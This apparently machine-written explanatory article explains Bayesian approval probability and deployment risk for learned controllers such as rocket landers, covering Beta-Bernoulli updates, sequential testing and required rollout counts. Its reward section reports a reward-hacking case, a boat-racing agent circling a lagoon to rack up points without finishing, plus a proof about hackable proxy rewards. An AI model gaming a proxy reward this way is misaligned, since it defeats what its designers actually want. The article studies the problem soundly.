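# Bayesian approval probability and deployment risk for learned autonomous controllers

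## Estimating a controller's success probability from test rollouts

A learned autonomous controller is a program that steers a machine using a rule acquired through training rather than one written by an engineer. Before such a program lands a rocket or flies a drone, someone has to decide whether it is reliable enough to deploy, usually based on a batch of test runs that each end in success or failure. Bayesian inference represents the controller's unknown chance of success as a probability distribution and updates that distribution as results come in. The approval probability is the probability, given the results, that the true chance of success meets a required level. The deployment risk is the probability that it does not, which equals one minus the approval probability.

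Most learned controllers are neural networks that engineers train by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely in simulation to turn a satellite to a chosen orientation, then ran it in orbit on the 4.2 kg InnoCube, launched in January 2025. Once a second, the controller converts sensor readings into torque commands for three spinning wheels.

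It is sometimes possible to prove mathematically that a controller behaves correctly. But *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) points out that proof methods typically place strict limits on how complex the controller and the model of its surroundings can be. Most learned controllers therefore have to be evaluated by testing.

### From a landing to a success or a failure

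A rollout is one complete test run of a fixed controller, from some starting state to an end such as touchdown, a crash or a time limit. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) count a simulated landing as a success only if it meets every one of several conditions at touchdown. In the simulator's units, the vehicle must be within 0.20 of the target position, with a vertical speed of at most 0.15, a horizontal speed within 0.15 of the intended value and a pitch angle within 0.10 of level. The contact reading on each of its two legs must be at least 0.50.

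Failures tend to occur together, so multiplying the pass rates for separate conditions does not give the rate at which all of them hold. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) ran a simulated rocket lander 100,000 times. It missed the pad 3,179 times, came down too fast 491 times and drifted sideways too fast 452 times. If those faults were independent, the expected number of landings with all three, calculated from these counts, would be less than one, but there were 366.

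The choice of success conditions matters a good deal. Chowdhury and Joshi's conditions cover position and the two speeds but not tilt, and one landing they counted as a success touched down leaning at 50.71°. Their overall success rate was 96.656%. They do not report the rate with a 10° tilt limit added, but 5% of the successes leaned by more than 10.149°, so that rate can be at most about 91.8%. The measured rate would therefore meet a 95% requirement without the tilt limit but not with it.

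In real flights, too, the number of successes depends on how success is defined. Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*, flew a drone onto a platform that reproduced a ship's heave. Going by their percentages, 51 of 51 flights succeeded if the drone only had to land, 49 if its speed relative to the deck had to be within 0.5 m/s when the motors cut out, and 34 if it had to land at the first attempt.

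In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend writing down the definition of success before testing starts. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it back. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success.

### Success probability and the operating distribution

The success probability, p, is the chance that a rollout succeeds when its starting conditions and disturbances come at random from the operating distribution. That distribution describes how often each wind speed, starting height, sensor error and so on occurs. Write p(ζ) for the controller's chance of success under one particular set of conditions ζ. Then p is the average of p(ζ) over all conditions, each weighted by how often it comes up:

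p = E[p(ζ)], with ζ drawn from the operating distribution.

So p depends on both the controller and the conditions. Chowdhury and Joshi's lander succeeded in 98.84% of rollouts with no random weather and in 88.07% of those in the most severe fifth of their weather scale. The overall rate of 96.656% depends on their mix of conditions, in which about 15% of rollouts are calm and the rest are spread evenly over the scale. If a launch site had calm days half the time and weather from the most severe fifth the other half, the same lander would succeed about 93.5% of the time and fail a 95% requirement that it met on the original mix.

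Conditions can also change unintentionally. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding robot succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, the same controller succeeded in 0 of 8 runs from the same arrangements.

### Reward and success probability

The total reward per run, which training also produces, measures something different from p, so a high reward does not necessarily mean a high p. In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard practice task for reinforcement learning, the reward is a sum of many terms. It rises as the craft gets nearer the pad, slows down and straightens up, and it falls with every frame of engine use. A safe landing adds 100 points, a crash subtracts 100, and a run that scores at least 200 counts as a solution.

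In a hypothetical example, controller A flies efficiently and scores 300 in 90% of its runs, but crashes in the other 10% and scores −100. Controller B is slower and uses more fuel. It scores 240 in 99% of its runs and crashes in the other 1%, also scoring −100. A averages 260 points and B averages 236.6, so A ranks higher by reward even though it crashes ten times as often.

Real training runs have produced worse failures than this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a boat-racing game in which the reward was the game's score. The trained program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without completing the course.

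*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all possible randomised controllers, two rewards that rank controllers differently can have this property only if one of them is constant. If neither is constant, some change of controller raises the stand-in reward while lowering the true one. How often training leads to such a change is an empirical question.

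A gradual reward is still useful in training, because early attempts nearly all fail and a success-or-failure signal would give an untrained controller almost nothing to learn from. *WaveLander* (2026), which trains drones to land on rocking platforms, therefore uses a soft tilt level in the reward and a separate hard limit at touchdown to decide success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for keeping safety out of the reward total altogether, because violations can be rare but catastrophic. An average over many runs hides such events.

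### Why the observed success rate is not enough

The obvious estimate of p is the observed success rate, s successes divided by n rollouts. The simplest decision rule is to approve the controller when that rate exceeds the required success probability, p₀. Jiang and Yang use this rule as their baseline, with p₀ set at 0.95. They object that it treats 10 successes in 10 rollouts the same as 200 in 200, approving the controller in both cases because the rate is 100%.

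The longer of the two records is much stronger evidence. A controller with a true p of 0.90, well short of the requirement, gets through 10 rollouts without a failure about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but gets through 200 less than once in a billion attempts. Even 20 successes in 20 rollouts leave p quite uncertain. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower end of the standard 95% confidence interval for that result at 83.2%.

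Tests of this size are common. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn from video, typically used 20 rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on real hardware. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the TRI LBM Team planned 200 in simulation and 50 on hardware. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 rollouts per controller.

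### The Beta-Bernoulli update

A better method has to carry the number of rollouts along with the rate. The standard one starts from the Bernoulli model, which treats each rollout as the toss of a bent coin: success with probability p, failure with probability 1 − p, and the same p every time. For a given p, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes and f failures is

pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

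Bayesian inference represents uncertainty about p before the test with a probability distribution called the prior. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. Its density for p between 0 and 1 is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. When a = b = 1, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every value of p starts out equally plausible.

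Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the results. Both have the same form, powers of p and of 1 − p, so the exponents simply add. The outcome is another Beta distribution, called the posterior:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

With n = s + f, its mean and variance are

mean = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

variance = (a + s)(b + f) / [(a + b + n)²(a + b + n + 1)].

The prior parameters a and b enter the formula for the posterior mean just as s and f do, as though the tester had already seen a successes and b failures. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which applies the same update to the skills of software agents, calls a and b pseudo-counts. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed rate, s/n, with weights proportional to a + b and n. A prior with a + b in the hundreds can therefore outweigh a few real rollouts, while a prior with a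 + b = 2 has little effect after a few hundred.

Take a test of five rollouts under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), in which the third fails and the others succeed.

1. The first success gives Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3.
2. The second gives Beta(3, 1), with mean 3/4.
3. The failure gives Beta(3, 2), and the mean drops to 3/5.
4. The next success gives Beta(4, 2), with mean 2/3.
5. The last gives Beta(5, 2), with mean 5/7, or about 0.71.

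The order of the results does not affect the posterior. The posterior mean is below the observed rate of 0.80 because the prior's imagined record of one success and one failure pulls it towards one half. The variance is (5 × 2)/(7² × 8), about 0.0255, so the standard deviation is about 0.16. Five rollouts have narrowed the range of plausible success probabilities very little. A Beta(9, 1) prior, equivalent to nine successes in ten earlier runs, would instead give a Beta(13, 2) posterior with a mean of 0.87.

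The same arithmetic separates the records that the observed rate could not. These posteriors all start from the flat prior:

| Successes / rollouts | Observed rate | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 5 | 80% | Beta(5, 2) | 0.714 | 0.160 |
| 10 / 10 | 100% | Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 | 0.077 |
| 200 / 200 | 100% | Beta(201, 1) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 96,656 / 100,000 | 96.656% | Beta(96657, 3345) | 0.967 | 0.0006 |

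The last row is Chowdhury and Joshi's lander. Its standard deviation is tiny, but it measures only the uncertainty from a limited number of rollouts, not whether the weather mix was realistic or whether tilt belonged in the definition of success.

Robotics researchers use this posterior to report results. The TRI LBM Team plots it for each controller and task, and *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of memory in robot controllers, follows the same protocol. Jiang and Yang base the deployment decision on it, approving a controller when enough of the posterior lies at or above p₀.

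### What the model assumes

The Bernoulli model assumes that the success probability p is the same in every rollout, so the controller must not change during the test. If an engineer retrains it halfway through, the results before and after belong to two different values of p. Pooling results from separately trained controllers can also mix different values of p. *WarmPrior* (2026) combines 200 rollouts from each of three training runs into one posterior, and warns that the result describes the pooled rate. A pooled rate of 94% could come from three controllers at 94%, or from two at 99% and one at 84%, and a user who deploys one of the three needs to know which. Settings outside the network must also stay fixed. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often the controller issues commands, or how much past data it receives, changes the system under test.

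The rollouts must also be independent draws from one distribution. Vincent and colleagues explain that this means one rollout's outcome does not influence another's, and conditions do not drift between rollouts, as they would if the light faded towards sunset. They advise fixing the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. Simulators make independence easier because each rollout can start from a fresh random seed, but they don't guarantee it. Version 3 of *Lunar Lander* resets the wind's random offset at the start of every episode, which Gymnasium lists as a fix to keep consecutive episodes independent. On real hardware, results can be correlated because rollouts share equipment and operators.

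Finally, the test rollouts must be separate from the training runs. A controller has adapted to the runs it trained on, so its success rate on them is likely to overstate how well it will do on new ones. Jiang and Yang count only rollouts that they generate after freezing the controller. Shankar and colleagues had five half-hour recordings of ship motion, trained on four, and kept the fifth for validation and testing.

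Choosing between controllers by their test scores can similarly inflate the estimated success probability, even with no further training. Suppose an engineer saves ten versions of a controller, each with a true p of 0.90, runs each one 20 times and keeps the one with the most successes. The chance that at least one version succeeds in all 20 runs is about 73%. Estimating p only from a fresh set of rollouts of the chosen version removes this bias.

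## Approving a controller on its posterior probability

The posterior distribution shows which values of the success probability p are plausible after a test. The most direct way to turn it into a decision is to approve the controller if the posterior probability that p meets the requirement is high enough.

### Approval probability and deployment risk

The approval probability, q, is the posterior probability that p is at least p₀. On a graph of the posterior density, it is the area to the right of p₀. After s successes and f failures, starting from a Beta(a, b) prior,

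q = P(p ≥ p₀ | data) = 1 − F(p₀; a + s, b + f).

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the Beta distribution, which gives the probability that p is at or below a chosen value. Spreadsheets and statistics packages include it.

With the flat prior, q can also be worked out by hand. If n + 1 points are drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the (s + 1)th smallest follows a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, which is exactly the posterior. So q is the probability that this point lies above p₀. That happens only when at least f + 1 of the points lie above p₀, and each point does so with probability 1 − p₀. Therefore q equals the chance that a controller with a success probability of exactly p₀ would fail at least f + 1 times in n + 1 rollouts.

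Suppose a controller succeeds in 49 of 50 rollouts and the requirement is 0.95. A controller with p exactly 0.95 has a 0.073 chance of no failures in 51 rollouts and a 0.196 chance of exactly one. The remaining 0.731 is q. The same 50 results give very different values of q for other requirements:

| Required success probability, p₀ | Approval probability, q | Deployment risk, 1 − q |
|---|---|---|
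| 0.85 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 0.95 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.99 | 0.092 | 0.908 |

The deployment risk, which Jiang and Yang call the posterior false-approval risk, is the posterior probability that p is below p₀. It equals 1 − q, so when q is 0.73 the deployment risk is 0.27, and reporting it alongside q adds no information.

The deployment risk also differs from the chance that the next run fails. After 49 successes in 50 rollouts, that chance is one minus the posterior mean, 2/52 or about 3.8%, while the deployment risk at a 0.95 requirement is 27%. The deployment risk also doesn't depend on how much harm a failure would do. A landing just outside the target area and a crash that destroys the vehicle each count as one failure.

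### Approve, reject or keep testing

Jiang and Yang recalculate q after every rollout and choose between three actions:

- approve the controller if q is at least 0.95;
- reject it if q is at most 0.05;
- otherwise, run another rollout.

The paper allows no decision before 30 rollouts and ends testing at 100, which leaves a controller undecided if q is still between the two thresholds. It describes both limits as settings for its experiment, not certification requirements.

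With these settings, the rule needs a minimum number of rollouts before it can reject a controller. Under the flat prior, the probability that p is at least 0.95 is exactly 0.05 before any testing, so without a minimum the rule would reject every controller before its first rollout. It would also reject a controller that succeeded in four of its first five rollouts, because q would be 0.033.

The figure 0.95 appears twice in this rule, with different meanings. The required success probability, p₀ = 0.95, means that at least 95 of every 100 landings must succeed in the long run. The approval threshold, also 0.95, is the minimum value of q, the probability that the controller meets that requirement given what the tester knows. More testing can change q, but it doesn't change the controller's actual success probability, p. An approved controller may fail one landing in 20 and still meet the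 requirement, and there may be up to a one in 20 chance that it fails more often than that.

The approval threshold and the required success probability can differ. After the 49 successes in 50 rollouts above, a tester with an approval threshold of 0.95 would approve the controller if the required success probability were 0.90, but would continue testing if it were 0.95 or 0.99.

### The case for deciding on the posterior

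Someone deciding whether to deploy a controller wants to know q, the probability that it is good enough given the test results. A conventional significance test instead gives the probability of results at least this good from a controller that only just misses the requirement. A small value is evidence that the controller under test is not such a controller, but it is not the probability that the controller is adequate. Calculating q from the test results requires a prior, and supporters of the posterior rule prefer to state that prior openly.

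The approval probability also depends on the amount of testing. With the flat prior and a requirement of 0.95, q is 0.43 after 10 successes in 10 rollouts and 0.99997 after 200 in 200. The same rule therefore calls for more rollouts in the first case and approval in the second.

A third advantage is that testers can update q after every rollout. Suppose a controller succeeds 49 times in a row, which brings q to 0.923. A failure on the 50th rollout lowers it to 0.731, and a success on the 51st raises it only to 0.741. Failures move q much more than successes do because a controller near the 0.95 requirement should succeed nearly every time, so one more success is only weak evidence that it meets the requirement.

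Updating the posterior during testing lets testers stop early when a controller is clearly good or clearly bad, and use the rollouts they save on closer cases. Jiang and Yang measure the saving as the average share of the maximum number of rollouts left unused. If testing stopped after 40 rollouts on average, out of a maximum of 100, the saving would be 60%.

Stopping a test early does not change how the posterior is calculated. Ten successes followed by a failure give the same posterior whether the tester had planned to run 11 rollouts or to stop at the first failure. The decision to stop depends on the results so far and not directly on p, so it contributes the same factor for every value of p, which cancels in Bayes' rule. The stopping rule does affect how often a particular inadequate controller would be approved, which is why people who want to limit that frequency object to this approach.

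### Conformance probability in measurement standards

Metrologists, who study measurement, were using this kind of probability well before anyone applied it to learned controllers. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), also known as JCGM 106, is a guide to deciding whether a product meets its specification when the measurements are uncertain. One of its examples is a grocery scale that must read between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g when it holds a standard 1 kg weight.

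The guide defines the conformance probability as the probability that an item fulfils a specified requirement. The specific consumer's risk is the probability that a particular accepted item does not fulfil it. If the item is a controller and the requirement is p ≥ p₀, the conformance probability is q, and the specific consumer's risk is the deployment risk of an approved controller.

The third option, more testing, gets little attention. OIML's guide mentions that an inspector might take another measurement, but analyzes only the choice between accepting and rejecting. Its introduction describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of falling short.

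Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) extend the guide's scheme from measured quantities, such as weight, to the proportion of defective items in a batch or production process. With a Beta prior on that proportion, the conformance probability comes from the same Beta calculation as q, with a maximum defect rate in place of a minimum success rate.

Göb and colleagues also compare this with the consumer's risk in another standard, ISO 3534-2, which is the probability of accepting a process whose true defect rate has some fixed, unacceptable value. They call that number "operationally useless" during an inspection, because the inspector does not know the true defect rate. They consider it useful for designing a test, before any results are in, when the buyer can name an intolerable defect rate. They see the two kinds of risk as complementary.

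A standard sampling plan can look very different from these two points of view. For batches of 1,200 items and a quality limit of 1% defective, the inspector following ISO 2859-1 examines 80 items and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. This plan accepts a process with exactly 1% defective items about 95% of the time, which protects producers who meet the limit. But if the inspector finds two defective items and accepts the batch, Göb and colleagues' formula for a production process, with a flat prior, gives a probability of only about 5% that the true defect rate is within the limit, so the specific consumer's risk is about 95%. Approving a controller after 78 successes in 80 rollouts would be equivalent if the required success rate were 99%.

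The flat prior is pessimistic for a modern factory, and Göb and colleagues find that a prior reflecting good past quality lowers the consumer's risk. But the risk stays high under both priors for results right at the edge of acceptance.

The global consumer's risk is the overall probability that a process is inadequate and the inspector accepts it. Their formula multiplies the probability of each result that leads to acceptance by the specific consumer's risk given that result, then adds the products. If a tester approves controllers only when the deployment risk is at most 5%, every specific risk in the sum is at most 5%, so on average no more than 5% of approved controllers will fall short. This holds even if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop testing.

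However, the guarantee holds only if the success probabilities of the controllers that come up for testing follow the prior distribution. It also covers the approved controllers as a group, so it does not limit the chance of approving any particular bad one. Jiang and Yang have not used repeated simulation to check how often their own approvals would be wrong, and list this as future work.

### Verifying plans by simulation

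Computer scientists reached the same rule through software verification. In statistical model checking, they simulate a system many times to judge whether it satisfies a formal requirement often enough. Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, start from a flat prior, update a Beta distribution after each simulation and calculate the probability that the success rate meets the required level. Their algorithm accepts the system when this probability reaches a required confidence and rejects it when the probability of falling short does. With a required confidence of 0.95, these are the same thresholds Jiang and Yang use.

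The Beta calculation also predates 2017. Belzner and Gabor take it from work on Bayesian model checking published in 2009 and 2010. Some methods in that field use a Bayes factor to decide when to stop instead. Jiang and Yang cite JCGM 106 but not this work, so researchers in two fields seem to have arrived at the rule separately.

Belzner and Gabor add a way to handle uncertainty in the simulator. Suppose a robot has made ten moves and two of them failed. Its true failure rate could be 20%, but it could also be 10% or 35%. Before each simulation, the algorithm draws a failure rate at random from the posterior. The simulated successes and failures then reflect both chance within a run and uncertainty about the robot's surroundings.

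Belzner and Gabor tested the algorithm on a 10 × 10 grid with randomly placed obstacles. An agent started in one corner with a plan of ten moves, and each move had some chance of going in the opposite direction. The agent knew this chance only from ten observed moves. A plan met the requirement if the agent would hit fewer than three obstacles in at least 90% of runs, and the required confidence was 0.95. Belzner and Gabor estimated each plan's true success rate from 10,000 simulations to find out which decisions were wrong.

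Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both stayed within the 5% limit. A simplified version of the algorithm, which treated the observed failure rate as the true one, exceeded the limit for wrong acceptances. This could happen when failures are missing from the data by chance. If an agent's moves fail 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance of no failures in ten moves, and the simplified version would then simulate a world in which moves never fail.

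The 5% result is an average over many random plans, and a plan close to the 90% requirement can do much worse. The algorithm has no minimum number of simulations, and with these settings it rejects any plan that fails either of the first two. A plan that succeeds in 92% of simulations should pass, but it has a 15% chance of failing at least one of those two. Many of the random plans in the test were presumably so good or so bad that the decision was easy.

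Belzner and Gabor warn that their error bounds may depend closely on the prior for the simulator's unknown setting, which here is the failure rate of moves. This prior is separate from the flat prior on the plan's success rate. In their test, it matched the true distribution, because they drew the true failure rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent started with a uniform prior over the same range. The experiment therefore shows that the method can keep its errors within the limit when this prior is right, but does not test what happens when it is wrong.

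### Balancing reward and safety during training

The approval probability can also guide training. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, use it to decide how much a controller should care about reward compared with safety while it is still learning. If c is the required confidence, the weight on reward is

λ = max(0, q − c) / (1 − c),

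and the weight on avoiding safety violations is 1 − λ. With c = 0.98, training ignores reward completely while q is at or below 0.98. At q = 0.99 the two goals get equal weight, and as q approaches 1 nearly all the weight moves to reward.

Belzner and Wirsing tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, Particle Dance, the controller had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible, but could come within a set distance of it only a limited number of times. At least 85% of runs had to stay within this limit, with a confidence of 0.98. Training lasted 60,000 runs. After every 1,000 runs, they froze the current controller and tested it on up to 1,000 new ones.

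The share of acceptable runs settled just above 85%, as the weighting should produce, since any further caution would reduce the reward. The confidence measured on the frozen controllers rose during training. But following closely conflicts with keeping a distance, and training could still produce controllers that violated the requirement, so the separate test was needed to catch them.

Belzner and Wirsing also compared their method with one that set the weight from the observed success rate, which was more cautious than required and earned less reward. This is limited evidence for the Bayesian calculation, because the two formulas differ in more than their treatment of uncertainty. If 900 of 1,000 runs are acceptable, the simpler formula gives reward a weight of one third, (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), while the Bayesian formula gives it a weight close to 1, because q is almost 1. Some of the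 difference in caution would remain even with unlimited data.

Obstacle Run was the easier task. The controller had to reach a corner of a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a moving obstacle, and at least 90% of runs had to be acceptable, again with a confidence of 0.98. In this task, reaching the corner quickly also helped the controller avoid collisions, because it left less time for them. The controllers learned to exceed the requirement comfortably.

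Obstacle Run also shows why a value of q from training cannot replace a test. Early controllers collided often, and their failures stayed in the count after the controller had improved, so the running estimate of q was at first too low. If a controller got worse during training, the estimate could be too high. Belzner and Wirsing advise caution with running estimates because the controller keeps changing, and note that tests of a frozen controller don't have this problem.

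### Approving manufacturing processes

Before their landing study, Jiang and Yang applied the posterior rule to factory processes in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026). The paper deals with the capability index Cpk, a common measure of the margin by which a process stays within its specification. Cpk is the distance from the process average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. A typical requirement is 1.33, and many manufacturers simply approve a process when its estimated Cpk reaches that figure.

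Jiang and Yang instead approve a process when the posterior probability that its true Cpk is below the requirement is no more than a tolerated level. They derive this level from the costs of the two possible errors. This is the same as capping deployment risk. The calculation differs because Cpk is computed from measurements rather than counts of successes. In place of a Beta posterior, they use a normal distribution centred on the estimate, or resample the data when the measurements are clearly not normal.

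They applied the posterior rule to 880 dimensions of manufactured products, with 32 measurements of each. The plain threshold approved 396 dimensions, and the posterior rule approved 331 with a tolerated risk of about 4.8%. All 65 changes were from approval to rejection, mostly for dimensions whose estimated index was only slightly above 1.33. Nobody knows the true capability of these dimensions, so the comparison shows how much stricter the posterior rule is but not how many of the 65 rejections were correct.

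Jiang and Yang (2026) examine the weakness of the plain threshold in a companion paper from the same month, *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. They prove that if the true index exactly equals the requirement, the chance of approval generally tends to one half as the sample grows. More data narrows the range of indices for which the decision is close to a coin toss, in proportion to 1/√n, but never removes it. The same applies to a controller judged on its observed success rate. If its true success rate p is very slightly below p₀, it will pass nearly half the time, even after many rollouts.

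The "acceptance probability" in that paper is the long-run share of repeated samples that would lead to approval of a process with a known capability. It differs from q, which is a probability about an unknown capability after one particular sample. Jiang and Yang calculate that a manufacturer with 32 measurements should demand an estimated index of about 1.62, instead of 1.33, to reduce the acceptance probability to 5% for a process exactly at the requirement.

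## How the number of rollouts changes the approval probability

For a fixed prior, the approval probability depends on the number of rollouts, the number of failures, and the required success probability. All calculations here use the flat prior and, unless stated otherwise, an approval threshold of 0.95. Other priors change the counts.

### The binomial formula

In symbols, the hand calculation of q under the flat prior is

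q = P(Binomial(n + 1, 1 − p₀) ≥ f + 1),

where Binomial(n + 1, 1 − p₀) is the number of failures in n + 1 independent rollouts that each fail with probability 1 − p₀.

The formula also follows from two identities in NIST's *Incomplete Beta Functions*, a standard mathematical reference. The first swaps success and failure, so that 1 − F(p₀; s + 1, f + 1) equals F(1 − p₀; f + 1, s + 1). The second turns this into a sum of binomial probabilities, from f + 1 failures to n + 1.

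With a flat prior, the deployment risk, 1 − q, equals the chance that a controller exactly at the requirement would have at most f failures in n + 1 rollouts. A conventional significance test calculates the same chance for n rollouts, so the two calculations differ only by one extra successful rollout. However, only the deployment risk is the probability that the controller falls short of the requirement, given the observed rollouts.

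When no rollout has failed, q is the chance of at least one failure in n + 1 rollouts:

q = 1 − p₀ⁿ⁺¹.

If no rollout has failed, each further success multiplies the deployment risk by the requirement p₀. When p₀ is 0.95, about 14 successes in a row halve the risk. The approval probability is 0.80 after 30 rollouts without a failure and 0.93 after 50, and it first reaches 0.95 after 58.

### What each failure costs

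A failure during the test does not rule out approval, but it makes the test longer. These are the smallest numbers of rollouts that give a q of at least 0.95 when the requirement is also 0.95:

| Failures | Fewest rollouts | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 100% |
| 1 | 92 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 123 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 152 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 335 | 97.0% |

The first failure adds 34 rollouts to the number needed for approval, the second adds 31 and the third 29. The number added by each further failure falls slowly towards 20, the average gap between failures for a controller exactly at the requirement. A controller with a success probability of 0.98 fails about once in 50 rollouts. This gap is longer than the number of rollouts each failure adds, so the controller tends to get closer to approval. One that fails more than once in 20 rollouts gets further from approval over time, except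 during lucky runs.

Jiang and Yang stop testing after 100 rollouts, so their rule can approve a controller only after rollout 58 if no rollout has failed, or after rollout 92 if exactly one has. A controller that fails twice cannot be approved, because approval would then take at least 123 rollouts.

The approval probability after a full 100 rollouts falls quickly as failures are added:

| Successes in 100 | Approval probability, q |
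|---|---|
| 100 | 0.994 |
| 99 | 0.964 |
| 98 | 0.886 |
| 97 | 0.749 |
| 96 | 0.573 |
| 95 | 0.393 |

With 95 successes, the observed rate equals the requirement, but q is below one half because the posterior is lopsided, with a long tail below 0.95 and little room above it.

Rejection can come sooner than approval. Four failures in the first 30 rollouts give a q of 0.018, low enough to reject the controller as soon as the rule allows a decision. After 100 rollouts, rejection requires nine failures. A controller that has not met either threshold earlier will still be undecided at 100 rollouts if it has failed two to eight times, an observed success rate of 92% to 98%.

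### Controllers close to the requirement

The controllers that take longest to judge are those whose success probability p is close to p₀. In n rollouts, a controller exactly at the requirement fails n(1 − p₀) times on average, with a standard deviation of √(np₀(1 − p₀)). For q to reach 0.95, the controller under test must have about 1.645 standard deviations fewer failures than that. If its observed rate matches p, it has n(p − p₀) fewer. This gap grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with √n. Setting the gap equal to 1.645 standard deviations and solving for n gives

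n ≈ 2.7p₀(1 − p₀) / (p − p₀)².

Halving the margin over the requirement therefore makes the test about four times as long, in line with the 1/√n rule that Jiang and Yang proved for capability indices. For a requirement of 0.95, the binomial formula gives these approximate lengths when the observed success rate matches p:

| Success probability, p | Rollouts for q to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 155 |
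| 0.97 | 340 |
| 0.96 | 1,330 |
| 0.955 | 5,200 |

Even 960 successes in 1,000 rollouts give a q of only 0.92. An individual test can take many more or fewer rollouts than these figures, because the observed success rate varies by chance.

If p is exactly 0.95, more testing does not help, because after any large, fixed number of rollouts, q is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A controller with a p of 0.951 meets the requirement, but showing this would take around 130,000 rollouts. Few testers would think that worth the effort, since the controller succeeds only once more in every 1,000 runs than one exactly at the requirement.

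Engineers can shorten a test by building a controller that comfortably exceeds the requirement. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, calculates test sizes by assuming that the true failure probability is about half the permitted one. If the limit is 5% and the controller fails 2.5% of the time, the binomial formula gives about 220 rollouts. If the limit is 1% and it fails 0.5% of the time, the formula gives about 1,150. A careful planner would allow for more rollouts, because roughly half of such tests will have more failures than expected.

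### Stricter requirements

Raising the required success probability also lengthens the test, even for a controller that never fails. The table gives the number of failure-free rollouts needed at two approval thresholds:

| Required success probability, p₀ | Rollouts for q ≥ 0.95 | Rollouts for q ≥ 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 28 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 298 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 2,994 | 4,602 |

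Approval at the 0.95 threshold requires p₀ⁿ⁺¹ to be at most 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p₀ is close to 1 its logarithm is about −(1 − p₀), so approval requires roughly 3/(1 − p₀) rollouts. Since 1 − p₀ is the permitted failure rate, reducing that rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many rollouts.

A run of successes is good evidence only if an inadequate controller would probably have failed by then. A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of completing 100 without a failure, so after 100 straight successes, the approval probability for a requirement of 0.999 is only about 0.10.

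Raising the approval threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the test by about half, whereas raising the required success probability from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it about five times as long. Each failure also adds more rollouts under the stricter requirement. When the required success probability is 0.99, a single failure increases the minimum from 298 rollouts to 472.

### Ultra-high reliability

Life-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, have to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the traditional requirement as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. If each mission is a rollout and the limit is one failure in a billion, approval under the flat prior would take about 3 billion rollouts without a failure. At ten hours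 each, they would total about 3.4 million years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA make a similar calculation without a prior. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

They also consider testing faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each response in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 16 days. But a digital flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real time. Checking whether a response is correct can also take much longer than producing it.

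Simulation makes it feasible to test a learned controller on 3 billion landings. If each simulated landing takes one second of computing, they would take 95 years on one processor but only about five weeks on 1,000. To support the same claim about real landings, however, the simulator would have to include every cause of failure that matters at a level of one in a billion, and running more simulations cannot show that it does.

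Another idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data.

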